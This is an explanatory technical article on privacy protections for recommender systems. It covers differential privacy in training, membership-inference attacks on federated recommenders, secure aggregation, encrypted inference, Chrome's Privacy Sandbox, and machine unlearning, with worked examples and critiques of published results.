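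Recall, the share of the films people actually watched that the model finds, understates how much differential privacy degrades recommendations. At ε = 1, the model for MovieLens 20M learned embeddings for only 5% of the films, about 1,000 out of 20,108. This barely affects recall because most viewing is of popular films, but it puts obscure films at a disadvantage.

Public information about items can reduce the loss because it needs no noise. A 2023 method by Curmei and colleagues, cited by Parsarad and Wagner, adds public item features to private matrix factorisation. A film's genre and cast could then help predict who would like it, even if few people have rated it.

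### Noise on large embedding tables

Most large recommenders are neural networks, which companies train by gradient descent. A gradient lists the small changes to the model's parameters that would reduce its error on an example. The standard private version, DP-SGD, takes a random batch of examples at each step and computes a separate gradient for each one. It shrinks any gradient longer than a limit C, sums the results, and adds Gaussian noise proportional to C. It then divides by the batch size and updates the model.

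Large embedding tables make DP-SGD difficult to use in recommenders. When Ben rated the novel, ordinary training changed only two rows, Ben's and the novel's. A table may have millions of rows, and a batch touches few, so nearly all the gradient is zero. Training software and hardware rely on this sparsity and skip the zeros. DP-SGD has to add noise to every row, including those the batch didn't touch. Otherwise, anyone who could compare the table before and after a step would see which products were in the batch.

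Berlowitz and colleagues, at Google, measured how much DP-SGD slows the training of an industrial model with a vocabulary of 5 million items. Ordinary training ran at 232 steps per second and DP-SGD at 1.3. At those speeds, the 20 million steps they give as a typical training run would take about a day with ordinary training and about 178 days with DP-SGD.

EANA, the researchers' alternative to full DP-SGD, adds noise only to the embedding rows that a batch touches. It ran at 70 steps per second but lacks DP-SGD's differential privacy guarantee. The researchers planted made-up examples in the training data and tested whether the model had memorised them. EANA greatly reduced memorisation at the higher of two noise levels, but only slightly at the lower one. The researchers state no epsilon for the industrial model. The noise multipliers were 0.01 and 0.001, and if "noise multiplier" has its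 usual meaning, noise that small would give no useful epsilon even with full DP-SGD.

DP-AdaFEST restores sparsity and keeps the guarantee. Ghazi, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Sparsity-Preserving Differentially Private Training of Large Embedding Models*, add a private selection stage to each training step:

1. Count how many examples in the batch use each embedding row.
2. Limit how much any one example can add to the counts.
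3. Add Gaussian noise to the counts.
4. Keep only the rows whose noisy count passes a threshold.
5. Run DP-SGD on those rows and leave the rest of the table unchanged.

An observer who sees which rows changed learns only the outcome of a noisy selection. The counts can tolerate much more noise than the gradients, so the selection uses little of the privacy budget. Noise levels σ₁ for the counts and σ₂ for the gradients together give the same privacy as a single noise level of 1/√(1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²). If the counts have five times as much noise as the gradients, a ratio that worked well in the tests, the gradients need only about 2% more noise than they would without the selection.

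On a public dataset of about 45 million ad impressions, the method made the gradient more than 500,000 times smaller than under DP-SGD, while lowering AUC by less than 0.005. The reduction in training time is much smaller, though Huang and Zhang (2023) suggest in *Sparsity-preserving differentially private training* that it could be twentyfold. On data collected over 24 days, the gradient was still more than 10,000 times smaller. Changes in the data over time generally affected private training more than ordinary training, which is a concern for shops with seasonal trade.

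An embedding row that few examples in a batch use will usually fall below the threshold, so an obscure product's embedding seldom changes. Raising the threshold speeds up training but makes these updates even rarer.

### What advertising models lose at each epsilon

The most detailed published figures for DP-SGD on commercial data come from advertising, where models resemble recommenders and rely on large embedding tables. In *Private Ad Modeling with DP-SGD*, Denison, Ghazi and colleagues (2023) trained models to predict whether someone will click on an ad, whether a click will lead to a conversion such as a purchase, and how many conversions will follow. The table shows how much higher the loss was on each task with DP-SGD than with non-private training. For the first two tasks, loss means 1 − AUC. For the third, it is a standard error measure for counts.

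| Epsilon, one training example | Clicks | Conversion or not | Number of conversions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 16.1% | 10.0% | 97.0% |
| 1 | 13.6% | 9.5% | 85.7% |
| 3 | 8.8% | 8.6% | 68.2% |
| 5 | 7.4% | 7.8% | 67.1% |
| 10 | 6.3% | 7.3% | 60.6% |
| 50 | 5.6% | 5.8% | 41.2% |

(For clicks at ε = 0.5, the paper's text gives 15.8%, the increase from 0.1943 to 0.2250.)

Much of the performance penalty from DP-SGD remains at ε = 50, which gives no real privacy guarantee, because limiting each gradient distorts training even when there is little noise. For click prediction, the penalty at ε = 50 is 5.6%, about two-fifths of the penalty at ε = 1. A company that has accepted DP-SGD at ε = 50 could therefore get a real guarantee by moving to ε = 1, which would add eight percentage points to the penalty. Penalties of 10% to 16% may be tolerable when predicting clicks, but the model for the number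 of conversions lost most of its value by this measure.

The training settings had to be retuned for good results, because those copied from the non-private model did badly. Larger batches helped by making the noise small relative to the sum of the gradients. At ε = 0.5, using 16 times as many examples per batch and training for longer raised the AUC from 0.750 to 0.774.

Denison and colleagues also found that, with an efficient way to compute gradient lengths, training was about as fast as usual except with very small batches. They timed their model on a single processor. Berlowitz and colleagues measured a slowdown, perhaps because their 5-million-item model ran on many machines that had to send each other the noisy gradients.

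The unit of privacy in these results is one training example, such as one ad shown to one person. Narra and Zhang (2022) write in their introduction to the work, *Private Ads prediction with DP-SGD*, that differential privacy protects "user-level information", which is misleading here. If Dev saw thirty ads, ε = 0.5 per example gives him only ε = 15 by the conversion rule. The results in the table are therefore not comparable with those of DPALS, which protects a user's whole history.

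Some services can lose less accuracy by protecting less of the data. Chua and colleagues assume that an attacker already knows certain facts about an ad impression, such as the site that showed it, so they protect only the other facts and the outcome. Their method first trains on the known facts, with randomised response applied to the outcomes, and then runs DP-SGD on everything. It did better than either stage alone across a wide range of epsilons. However, the public datasets lack descriptions of their columns, so the researchers chose the "sensitive" ones arbitrarily. The gain for a real service would depend on what its attackers already know.

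### Who loses most

Average accuracy can hide large differences between customers. Parsarad and Wagner trained four types of recommender with interaction-level privacy, using film ratings from MovieLens-1M and business reviews from Yelp. They compared DP-SGD with local noise. They scored each model's top 10 recommendations by NDCG, which runs from 0 to 1 and weights relevant items more heavily when they appear near the top.

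DP-SGD reduced the score of neural collaborative filtering the least, by under 10% at ε ≈ 1. Two forms of matrix factorisation lost more. A variational autoencoder, which compresses each person's history and then reconstructs it, was the most sensitive to DP-SGD. It also did badly on the Yelp data even without DP-SGD, probably because that data has so few interactions per business.

People with unusual tastes got the worst recommendations. The researchers counted the top 20% of items as popular and called users "niche" if fewer than half of their items were popular. With neural collaborative filtering and DP-SGD on the film data, niche users scored about 0.4, compared with about 0.7 for users with mixed tastes. Relaxing the privacy setting soon stopped helping niche users, and most of the overall improvement came from better ranking of popular items.

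Recommenders serve niche users poorly even without privacy noise, but matrix factorisation lost the most accuracy for these users when the researchers added it. Niche users also have the most to gain from privacy protection, since attacks on related-items lists work best on rare items and unusual combinations.

Neural collaborative filtering had the best scores, but under DP-SGD it recommended a much smaller part of the catalogue. On Yelp, its recommendations were also far worse than the other models' at matching the types of business that people had previously chosen. It apparently kept its accuracy by favouring popular items.

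In most other cases, strong privacy made recommendations less biased towards popular items. Parsarad and Wagner attribute this to the noise, which makes it harder for the model to distinguish popular items from unpopular ones. Small sellers gain little from this if their items are shown to the wrong people.

The local noise results need more caution. The paper gives the standard formula for randomised response, which adds false interactions as well as hiding real ones, but also says the method perturbs only positive feedback. If the experiments only removed real interactions, every interaction left in the data would be genuine, so the stated epsilons would not hold. That might also explain why accuracy changed so little with epsilon.

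Differential privacy also lengthens training, by widely varying amounts. For neural collaborative filtering, DP-SGD raised the time for one pass through the data from 70 to 107 seconds on MovieLens, but from 28 seconds to 21 minutes on Yelp.

### Checking a stated epsilon

An epsilon describes the whole process that handles the data, so the first check is whether the calculation includes every step. Tuning is often left out, even though an operator who trains fifty models on the same customers' data and keeps the best one has used that data fifty times. Neither Chien and colleagues nor Denison and colleagues count tuning in their epsilons, although methods for doing so exist.

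The calculation may also describe a slightly different algorithm from the one used. Ghazi and colleagues acknowledge that theirs assumes each example enters a batch independently at random, whereas their software shuffles the data and splits it into fixed-size batches. Steps outside training can also leak data. Parsarad and Wagner warn about services that first use private data to pick a small set of candidate items, because training the ranking model privately does not protect that step.

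The second check is to attack the system. Because an (ε, δ) guarantee limits every membership attack, an attack that beats the limit disproves the claim. Rearranging the first limit gives

ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ) / FPR)

Suppose an auditor creates 2,000 artificial customers and adds a random half of them to the training data. An attack flags 200 of the 1,000 included customers as members, and 10 of the 1,000 excluded ones. If δ is negligible, ε is at least ln(20%/1%), or about 3.0. Sampling error could account for part of that, but if the results for different customers are independent, even a cautious estimate gives about 2.3, so a claim of ε = 1 would be false.

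The choice must be random, because an attack that detects some other difference between the two groups can exceed the limit even on a perfectly private model. The artificial records must also match the claimed unit of privacy, with whole histories for user-level privacy and single interactions for interaction-level privacy. To test a joint guarantee, the attack must use only what other customers can see.

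An audit can show that a claimed epsilon is too low, but it can't confirm that the claim is correct. If the attack had flagged 10 people in each group, the true epsilon could still be 1, 10 or infinite. Confidence in a small epsilon has to come from the proof and from checking that the software meets the proof's assumptions.

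## Training without collecting raw data

Federated learning leaves people's interactions on their own phones or computers, which train the model and send updates to a server. The server therefore holds no log of interactions for a thief to copy, but the updates can reveal much of the same information.

### One round of federated training

A federated recommender splits the model in two. Each user's embedding stays on that user's device, while the server holds the item embeddings, which everyone shares. Yuan, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Interaction-level Membership Inference Attack Against Federated Recommender Systems*, describe the usual training round:

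1. The server picks a random group of devices and sends them the current item embeddings.
2. Each device combines these with its own user embedding and trains on the interactions it has stored.
3. The device keeps the new user embedding and sends back the new item embeddings.
4. The server averages the item embeddings from all the devices and starts the next round.

After enough rounds, Dev's phone can score every item with its private user embedding and build his top-K list itself.

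Federated training keeps the raw log off the training server, so someone who breaks in finds no dated history or user embeddings. This helps little if the company has the same records elsewhere, as a shop does because it has to know what it is delivering. Federated training is more useful for data that the company doesn't otherwise need. *RAIFLE* (Pham, Kulkarni and Houmansadr, 2025) gives the example of a search engine, which can work without knowing which results people click.

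Federated training doesn't protect the updates or the finished model. It even gives outsiders more access than a normal shop does, because every participating device receives the item embeddings. Chloe could save them after each round and look for changes, much as Calandrino and colleagues did with public lists. (A malicious device can also send false updates, which is a form of data poisoning.)

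### Real purchases among decoys

A device changes only the embeddings of the items it trains on, so the server can see which items those were. They include items the user has not bought, which the device picks at random and labels 0, because a model trained only on purchases would learn to predict that everyone buys everything. Yuan and colleagues used four of these random items for each real interaction.

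Suppose Dev's phone trains on his diabetes book and four decoys. In a simple model that turns the dot product into a probability of purchase, one training step changes an item's embedding by

step size × (label − predicted probability) × user embedding

The table uses Dev's embedding of (2, 0) and a step size of 0.1.

| Product | Label | Predicted probability | Change the server sees |
|---|---|---|---|
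| Diabetes book | 1 | 0.5 | (+0.10, 0) |
| Kettle | 0 | 0.3 | (−0.06, 0) |
| Chess set | 0 | 0.2 | (−0.04, 0) |
| Garden hose | 0 | 0.4 | (−0.08, 0) |
| Cookbook | 0 | 0.6 | (−0.12, 0) |

The server can tell that Dev bought the book because the book's embedding moved in the opposite direction to all the others. The changes also all lie along the direction of Dev's own embedding, so they reveal that direction even though his phone never sent the embedding.

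Decoys can also fail if a device draws new ones every time it trains, as it does in the algorithm that Yuan and colleagues print. If Dev has 40 purchases in a catalogue of 10,000 products and 200 embeddings change in each round, comparing two rounds would narrow the 200 to about 43, including all 40 purchases. Reusing the same decoys would prevent this.

### Inferring the labels

Real systems train for many steps, often through several neural layers, so the changes are rarely as clear-cut as in the table. Yuan and colleagues did little better than chance when they simply sorted the uploaded embeddings into two clusters. Their main attack, later known as IFed-MIA, trains on guesses.

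Researchers first trained three copies of a device's model. The second copy used the same data as the first but started from a different user embedding. The third also started from a different user embedding, and one item's label in its data was flipped. That item's embedding in the first copy was usually closer to its embedding in the second than in the third. The server can therefore test a guess about a label by training on it and checking how close the result is to what the device sent.

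With every other label known, this test was right 80% to 99.9% of the time, and over 90% in five of six settings. The survey by He and colleagues gives "over 90%" as the accuracy of the attack itself, but a real server doesn't know the other labels. The full attack has to guess them all:

1. The server lists the items whose embeddings changed.
2. It labels a random share of them as purchases, in line with the known ratio of decoys, and trains a shadow model on these guesses.
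3. It compares the shadow model's item embeddings with the uploaded ones and accepts the labels of the closest fifth.
4. It guesses the remaining labels again and repeats until it has found the expected number of purchases.

This can start because most items are decoys. Even if the server wrongly guesses that Dev bought the kettle, it still labels three of the five products correctly.

Yuan and colleagues scored the attack by F1, which combines the share of flagged items that are real purchases with the share of real purchases that the attack flags. The attack scored between 0.39 and 0.67, compared with 0.20 for random guessing. Since it flags roughly as many items as the user has bought, a score of 0.67 means about two-thirds of the flagged items were real purchases. People with few interactions were the most exposed.

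The server has to know the learning rate and the ratio of decoys to real interactions, but it normally chooses both and sends them to the devices.

Pham and colleagues later got much better results by replacing the random guesses with optimisation. Their attack lets each label take any value between "not bought" and "bought", then adjusts all the labels and a guessed user embedding together until the simulated update matches the real one. It reached an F1 of 0.98 on film data and 0.92 on data from the games shop Steam, compared with 0.59 and 0.67 for IFed-MIA. The Steam comparison is only approximate because the scores come from different versions of the dataset. These results leave little doubt that a server that sees individual updates can recover most of what a device trained on.

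CiCo-MIA, a 2026 attack by Chen and colleagues, trains a shadow recommender on interaction data from several devices. According to He and colleagues' survey, it then models how users and items influence each other and removes misleading effects by estimating what would change without a given relationship. The survey describes the attack as still effective against local noise because it kept about 30% of its performance, but that may not mean much. If an attack with an F1 of 0.67 kept only 30% of it, its F1 would be 0.20, which is chance in Yuan and colleagues' tests.

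Updates reveal more than just individual purchases. *Comprehensive Privacy Analysis on Federated Recommender System against Attribute Inference Attacks* (2022) trained a small neural network to infer users' private attributes from their updates. Ben Mokhtar and Simonet-Boulogne (2023) describe an attack that finds people with a shared interest by comparing the models their devices send. A server operator could, for example, choose a set of books about diabetes and look for users whose models favour them.

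### Noise and limits on updates

The standard defence is local differential privacy, in which each device adds noise to its update before sending it. Yuan and colleagues compared this with a defence of their own, which adds a penalty to the training objective:

recommendation loss + μ × (distance between the new and old item embeddings)

The penalty discourages changes to the shared item embeddings, so more of the learning happens in the private user embedding. Each table cell gives the attack's F1 score, followed by the share of held-back items that appeared in users' top ten recommendations. All results use the strongest noise level tested and μ = 1.

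| Recommender and data | No defence | Noise | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural, films | 0.59 / 36.9% | 0.25 / 17.0% | 0.21 / 35.3% |
| Neural, games | 0.67 / 66.5% | 0.22 / 22.2% | 0.21 / 59.6% |
| Neural, phone products | 0.65 / 21.8% | 0.21 / 12.2% | 0.32 / 21.2% |
| Graph, films | 0.39 / 40.7% | 0.24 / 31.4% | 0.17 / 38.7% |
| Graph, games | 0.60 / 69.4% | 0.22 / 51.2% | 0.22 / 54.7% |
| Graph, phone products | 0.43 / 18.0% | 0.22 / 15.6% | 0.33 / 16.2% |

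The most quoted result, for the neural recommender on games, was also the worst case. Noise cut the attack's F1 by 67% and recommendation accuracy by almost exactly as much (the survey gives 65%). The graph recommender lost between 13% and 26% of its accuracy at the same noise level. With a tenth of the noise, its accuracy on games barely changed, while the attack's F1 fell from 0.60 to 0.34.

The penalty usually harmed recommendations less, but Yuan and colleagues overstate its success when they write that it reduced the attack to random guessing in all cases. On phone products, the attack on the neural recommender never scored below 0.31. There is also reason to doubt the principle, because in Dev's example the book would still move in the opposite direction to the decoys if every change were a hundred times smaller.

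With the penalty in place, Pham and colleagues' attack scored 0.38 on films and 0.32 on games, higher than IFed-MIA. But their attack can flag any number of items, and with four decoys per purchase, flagging everything would score 0.33. The scores are therefore weak evidence of whether the penalty works. The penalty also has no formal guarantee.

Yuan and colleagues don't state an epsilon for their noise. The table shows how well Pham and colleagues' attack separated purchases from decoys at each epsilon they state.

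| Epsilon for one upload | AUC, films | AUC, games |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 20 | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| 100 | 0.56 | 0.72 |
| 500 | 0.74 | 0.90 |
| No noise | 1.00 | 0.96 |

An epsilon of 100 gives no useful privacy guarantee, yet it stopped most of this attack on the film data, though less of it on the games data. The figures for loss in quality come from a related task, ranking search results, where a simple model's score fell by about 5% at ε = 100 and 28% at ε = 1. Each epsilon covers only a single upload, and a device may send many. *United We Defend* (Bai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that defences each device applies on its own fail against strong attacks that track updates throughout training.

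### Secure aggregation

The server needs only the total of the updates, and secure aggregation lets it compute that total without access to individual updates. In the two-server version, each device splits every number in its update into two random-looking shares.

Suppose Dev's phone wants to add 0.10 to a number in the diabetes book's embedding, and Ana's phone, which drew the book as a decoy, wants to subtract 0.04. Dev's phone sends 7.31 to server A and −7.21 to server B. Ana's phone sends −2.58 and 2.54. Server A's total is 4.73 and server B's is −4.67, which together make 0.06, the correct sum. Neither server can work out Dev's number unless the two share what they received. (Real systems use a form of arithmetic in which a single share reveals nothing at all.)

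Ordinary secure aggregation uses a lot of bandwidth for recommenders because a device has to send a share for every item to hide which ones it changed from the servers. With a million products and 64 four-byte numbers per product, one upload is 256 megabytes.

*SecEmb* (Mai, Ding and colleagues, 2025) reduces this with function secret sharing. Dev's phone encodes an instruction such as "add this to product 4,071 and nothing to the rest" as two short keys, one for each server. Each server expands its key into shares for the whole catalogue, and neither key reveals the product. The phone uses the same method to download only the embeddings it needs without revealing which ones. Compared with the most efficient earlier protocol, SecEmb cut communication by up to 90 times and the user's computation by up to 70 times, with no loss of accuracy. Much of the work moves to the servers, which must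 go through the whole catalogue for each product that a phone requests or updates.

Secure aggregation hides a person's update only if the total also includes other people's real data. A dishonest server could group Dev's phone only with fake devices that send zeros, so that the total equals Dev's update. Pham and colleagues describe a subtler method for systems where the server supplies features describing each item. The server gives Dev's phone certain features and sets them to zero for everyone else, so only Dev's data affects the matching part of the total.

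In a search-ranking test, an attack on secure aggregation without noise recovered clicks perfectly, even with 1,000 participants. Adding local noise at ε = 500 reduced the attack's AUC to 0.75 with ten participants and 0.54 with 1,000, because the total includes everyone's noise. Combining secure aggregation with noise therefore protects people better than either does alone, provided that most participants are real, since fake devices can leave out their noise.

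### Encrypted computation and protected hardware

Homomorphic encryption lets a server compute on data it can't read. A user's device encrypts their history, the server runs the recommender on the encrypted data, and only that device can decrypt the result.

Looking up an embedding is normally trivial, but here the device must hide from the server which row it needs. The simple solution is for the device to send an encrypted list with a 1 for that row and a 0 for every other row. The server then multiplies this list by the whole table. Mahajan, Garimella and colleagues (2025) calculate in *HE-LRM* that, for an advertising model with 33.8 million rows, this would take over a gigabyte of upload per request and over a terabyte of storage on the server.

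The system compresses the tables by splitting row numbers into digits. For example, it could replace one table of 10,000 rows with two of 100 rows each, and the device would request rows 40 and 71 for product 4,071. A complete encrypted prediction then took 154 to 247 milliseconds on one graphics processor, or 88 to 103 seconds on a single thread of an ordinary processor.

That is fast enough for one prediction, but a ranking model may have to score a thousand candidates. Scoring them one at a time would take two and a half to four minutes, while LinkedIn allows only a few hundred milliseconds for a request. Processing several at once helps until the graphics processor runs out of memory.

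Choosing the top K items is also difficult because it requires comparisons. Homomorphic encryption handles addition and multiplication well, but *Hiding Your Awful Online Choices Made More Efficient and Secure* (2024) reports that multi-party computation is several orders of magnitude more efficient for comparisons. In multi-party computation, the device and the server compute a result together without revealing their inputs to each other.

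Training can also run in a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of a processor whose contents the machine's owner isn't supposed to be able to read. A user's device can check which program is running there before it sends any data. The program works on unencrypted numbers inside the sealed area, so it should need far less computation than homomorphic encryption.

| Method | What the operator learns | What customers still have to trust |
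|---|---|---|
| Federated training alone | Each device's update | That the operator doesn't analyse the updates |
| Secure aggregation with two servers | The total for each round | That the servers don't cooperate, and that the other participants are real |
| Homomorphic encryption | Neither the request nor the result | That the server runs the agreed computation |
| Protected hardware | Whatever the approved program releases | The chip's maker, the program, and the absence of flaws that leak data |

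HE-LRM encrypts requests to a trained model, so the operator still has to obtain training data. None of these methods limits what an attacker can infer from the recommendations.

### Chrome's Privacy Sandbox

The largest attempt to deploy these ideas was Google's Privacy Sandbox, a set of replacements for third-party cookies in advertising. These cookies are identifiers that let one company recognise the same browser on different websites, and many ad companies use them to follow people. Google announced in early 2020 that it would phase them out of Chrome.

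One of them, Protected Audience, moved part of the choice of adverts into the browser. If Dev looked at tents, the shop could have his browser add him to an interest group. When he later visited a news site, the browser ran the auction between advertisers, using some data from outside servers, so the ad company didn't need a record of both visits.

Sebbar, Odic and colleagues (2025) show in *CriteoPrivateAds* how this would have affected the models of Criteo, the advertising company where they work. About 80 of the roughly 140 features in their dataset combined a person's activity across websites, and Criteo could no longer have trained on them. Another 10 or so were available only inside the browser when it chose an advert. About 30 described behaviour on a single site, and Criteo could have received only a noisy 12-bit summary of them for training.

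Twelve bits allow 4,096 values. The limit matters for re-identification because three such values, if a company could link them to the same browser, have enough combinations to give everyone on Earth a different one. The noise came from randomised response, which, with 4,096 possible values, reports the true one with probability e^ε / (e^ε + 4,095). With ε = 1, only about one report in 1,500 would be correct. For half of the reports to be correct, ε would have to be about 8.3, which is too high to guarantee much privacy.

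To measure ad results, Chrome added noise to reports on individual adverts, while a trusted service added noise to totals over many users. Adding noise to totals requires less of it for the same epsilon, but users must trust the service. Chrome also proposed training ad models with DP-SGD on a trusted server, possibly in protected hardware, but this was still research in early 2025.

Google postponed the end of third-party cookies several times and in July 2024 proposed to let users choose instead. In April 2025 it dropped plans for a separate choice prompt. That October it said it would retire most of the Privacy Sandbox, including Protected Audience, because of low adoption. Advertisers probably had little reason to accept weaker signals while the cookies still worked.

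## Protections without a formal guarantee: regularisation, risk scores and unlearning

Differential privacy is proven to limit every attack. Many less demanding protections have no such proof. Their designers attack the protected recommender and report how badly the attacks do, so the evidence covers only the attacks the designers tried.

An adaptive test gives stronger evidence, because the attacker knows how the defence works and redesigns the attack to get around it. Zhang and colleagues judged Popularity Randomization only by how much it weakened their own attack. The defence gives each non-member 100 random items from the 1,000 most popular, so an attacker who knew this could identify anyone whose list contains an item outside the top 1,000 as a member.

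### Overfitting and simulated attackers

A model overfits when it learns accidental details of its training data in addition to patterns that hold for new data. It then predicts the interactions it trained on better than it predicts others, and many membership attacks exploit that difference.

Suppose Dev, who otherwise buys only camping gear, gives an accordion five stars. A model that never trained on this rating predicts two stars, while one that fits every known rating closely might predict 4.9. That 2.9-star jump is easy to detect. Regularisation means any measure that stops a model from fitting its training data too closely. With stronger regularisation, the prediction might rise only to 2.6.

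The λ penalty in matrix factorisation is one form of regularisation. Others are early stopping, which ends training before the model fits the training data too closely, and dropout, which switches off random parts of a neural network during training. Operators often use these measures anyway because they improve predictions on new data. They also reduce the average difference between members and non-members, but a rare interaction may still stand out.

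A more direct method includes a simulated attacker in the training. Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Interaction-level Membership Inference Attack against Recommender Systems with Long-tailed Distribution*, the paper that introduced the MINER attack, also propose a defence called RGL. The operator first trains a surrogate attacker, a classifier that tries to tell interactions in the training data from others. The recommender then trains to minimise

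recommendation loss + λ × (distance between the surrogate's outputs for members and for non-members)

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets of outputs have the same distribution. The parameter λ sets how much recommendation quality the operator will give up for protection.

Without the defence, MINER was correct about 82% of the time against a book recommender, compared with 50% for guessing. The table shows three of the seven surrogates the researchers tried. The hit ratio is the share of held-back items that appear in the recommendations.

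| Surrogate attacker | Fall in MINER's accuracy | MINER's accuracy afterwards | Fall in hit ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MINER itself | 37.9% | about 51% | 12.7% |
| Small neural network with MINER's features | 35.6% | about 53% | 12.5% |
| Linear regression with half of MINER's distance measures | 29.4% | about 58% | 10.9% |

(In their survey, He and colleagues give the first figure as 37.8%.) The best result required a surrogate identical to the real attack, but even a crude one gave most of the protection.

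Zhong and colleagues also compared RGL with DP-SGD. When each defence cut MINER's accuracy by 40%, to the level of guessing, RGL lowered the hit ratio by 14% and DP-SGD lowered it by 92%. RGL's advantage is large, but the comparison covers only protection against MINER, and DP-SGD also limits every other attack.

An accuracy of 51% also doesn't rule out an attack that identifies a few members reliably. Zhong and colleagues measured MINER's true positive rate at a 5% false positive rate before applying the defence, but they report only average accuracy afterwards. RGL also protected interactions with popular items better than those with rare items, which the researchers consider more sensitive.

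The evaluation did not include an adaptive attack. The seven surrogates varied what the defender knew about the attacker, but the attack was always MINER, which took no account of RGL. An adaptive attacker could train shadow models with RGL to learn what members look like after the defence.

Socially Adversarial Learning (SAL), which Zhao and colleagues proposed in 2025, uses a simulated attacker to hide friendships in social recommenders. According to He and colleagues' survey, its penalty is approximately

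√((μ⁺ − μ⁻)² + (σ⁺ − σ⁻)²)

where μ⁺ and σ⁺ are the mean and standard deviation of the surrogate's scores for pairs of friends, and μ⁻ and σ⁻ are those for other pairs.

Matching the mean and standard deviation of the two groups' scores can still leave friends exposed. Suppose half of the unconnected pairs score 0.4 and half score 0.6. Among pairs of friends, 2% score 1, 2% score 0 and the rest score 0.5. Both groups have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1, so the penalty is zero, yet every pair that scores 1 is a pair of friends.

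According to the survey, SAL improves defence by up to 6.0% but lowers recommendation quality by up to 9.7%. That looks like a poor trade, although the two maximums may come from different settings. He and colleagues mention no test against an attacker who knew about SAL.

### A risk score for each purchase

An operator can also leave training unchanged and measure which interactions are most exposed. *RecPS* does this with RecLiRA, the attack that compares a recommender with hundreds of shadow models. For each interaction, the score is

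ln(true positive rate ÷ false positive rate)

at whichever threshold makes it highest.

Suppose the shop wants to score the privacy risk of Dev's diabetes book purchase. It trains 500 shadow models, half of them on data that includes the purchase, and runs the attack on each.

| Threshold | Flagged among 250 models with the purchase | Flagged among 250 models without it | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
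| Strict | 200 (80%) | 2 (0.8%) | ln 100 = 4.6 |
| Medium | 225 (90%) | 10 (4%) | ln 22.5 = 3.1 |
| Loose | 245 (98%) | 50 (20%) | ln 4.9 = 1.6 |

The book's score is 4.6, so the attack is about 100 times as likely to output "member" if the model trained on the purchase as it is if the model didn't. Differential privacy limits the same ratio. If δ is negligible, a model with ε = 1 per interaction can't have a true score above 1.

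He and colleagues averaged these scores for each user and got values between 4.06 and 4.97, which correspond to ratios of about 58 to 144. They then tested whether the scores could guide deletion, using Amazon Digital Music and two recommenders. Deleting all the data of the 5% of users with the highest scores lowered the hit ratio of neural collaborative filtering by 37.05% and that of LightGCN by 10.79%. Deleting only the riskiest 70% of those users' interactions lowered the hit ratios by 15.56% and 9.71%, respectively. Selective deletion therefore avoided much of the loss in neural collaborative filtering but very little of it in LightGCN.

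The partial deletion counted as a success because every one of those users then had an average below the group's original minimum. That is a weak standard, since a user could meet it and still have a score typical of other users, which was above 4. Removing the highest numbers from a list also automatically lowers its average. However, the researchers recalculated the scores on the new model, and deleting interactions at random worked much less well.

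Deletion also slightly changed the scores of the remaining users, by −0.03 to +0.015. Between 10% and 20% of them became more exposed, an example of the "privacy onion effect", in which removing the most exposed records makes others easier to detect. A score therefore applies only to the dataset that produced it.

A low score is weak reassurance because it depends on the quality of the attack, so He and colleagues treat their estimate as a lower bound on the true risk. At MINER's reported true positive rate of 15% and false positive rate of 5%, the score would be ln 3, or 1.1. Dev's book could score 1.1 with a weak attack and 4.6 with a strong one, with no change in the actual risk.

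Even that holds only if the error rates are exact. In the example, the score depends on two false positives among 250 models, so the true false positive rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1% to 2.9%, and the score anywhere from 3.3 to 6.7. Choosing the best threshold afterwards also favours lucky results, so some scores will be too high.

Averaging creates a different problem because it can hide one high-risk purchase among many low-risk ones. Suppose the book scores 4.6 and each of Dev's 39 other purchases scores 0.5. His average is 0.6, which looks safe, but an attacker can still test for the book. If Dev buys 40 more everyday items that score 0.5 each, his average falls further, even though the shop now holds more data about him.

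In He and colleagues' own derivation, a user's total risk is at most the sum of the scores, which rises from about 24 to 44 in this example. They chose the average to avoid overestimating the risk for active users. The sum probably does overestimate it, because many purchases reveal the same thing, but the average can hide both a single exposed purchase and a risk that accumulates. A user deciding what to delete would be better off seeing the highest score and the sum as well.

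### Exact deletion

Deleting a purchase from the database leaves its influence in the trained model. Unlearning is the removal of that influence. Lubitzsch, de Rijke and Schelter (2026), in *ERASE*, a set of standard tests for unlearning in recommenders, define exact unlearning by comparison with a model that never saw the data. Let D be the training data, F the part to delete, A the training algorithm and U the unlearning algorithm. Unlearning is exact if

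Pr[U(A(D), D∖F, F) ∈ T] = Pr[A(D∖F) ∈ T]

for every set T of possible models, where D∖F is the data that remains. Under the formal definition of approximate unlearning, the two probabilities may differ by a factor of e^ε plus δ, in either direction. The symbols are those of differential privacy, but this epsilon measures how far the model is from a retrained one. Most approximate methods come with no proven epsilon at all.

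The simplest exact unlearning method is to retrain from scratch. Lubitzsch and colleagues interviewed senior team leaders at European companies whose recommenders serve millions of people. Retraining at these companies could take up to a day, and deletions took effect only at the next weekly or monthly retraining.

RecEraser, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2022, retrains only part of the system:

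1. Divide the customers or items into groups of similar size, keeping similar ones together.
2. Train a separate recommender on each group.
3. Train a small neural network to weight and combine the groups' predictions.
4. When someone requests deletion, remove the data and retrain the recommender for that group.

The weights in step 3 also come from the data, so exact deletion requires refitting them too. RecEraser adapts SISA, an earlier general method that puts records into groups at random. Random grouping works poorly for recommenders because it separates customers with similar tastes, whose purchases help to predict each other.

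With eight equal groups, one request requires retraining on about an eighth of the data. *Learning to Fast Unrank in Collaborative Filtering Recommendation* (2025) points out that this advantage disappears when requests come from many groups. Ten requests from random customers affect about six of the eight groups on average, and thirty affect nearly all of them. More groups would make each retraining faster but leave each recommender with fewer customers to learn from. *Recommendation Unlearning via Matrix Correction* (2023) adds that the quality of the separate recommenders varied widely and that the design is hard to fit into an existing system.

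He and colleagues' survey describes two successors that try to preserve more quality:

| Method | Change from RecEraser | Effect on speed |
|---|---|---|
| UltraRE | Forms balanced groups using optimal transport, a mathematical method for matching distributions at the lowest cost; combines predictions with logistic regression | Faster grouping and combining |
| LASER | Trains on the groups one after another, in a chosen order, so that patterns can carry over between them | Slower deletion, partly offset by early stopping and adjustments to the parameters |

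LASER is slower because later training builds on earlier training. If Dev is in the third of eight groups, removing Dev's data means restoring the model to its state before that group and repeating the training for groups three to eight. For a random customer, an average of four and a half groups need retraining.

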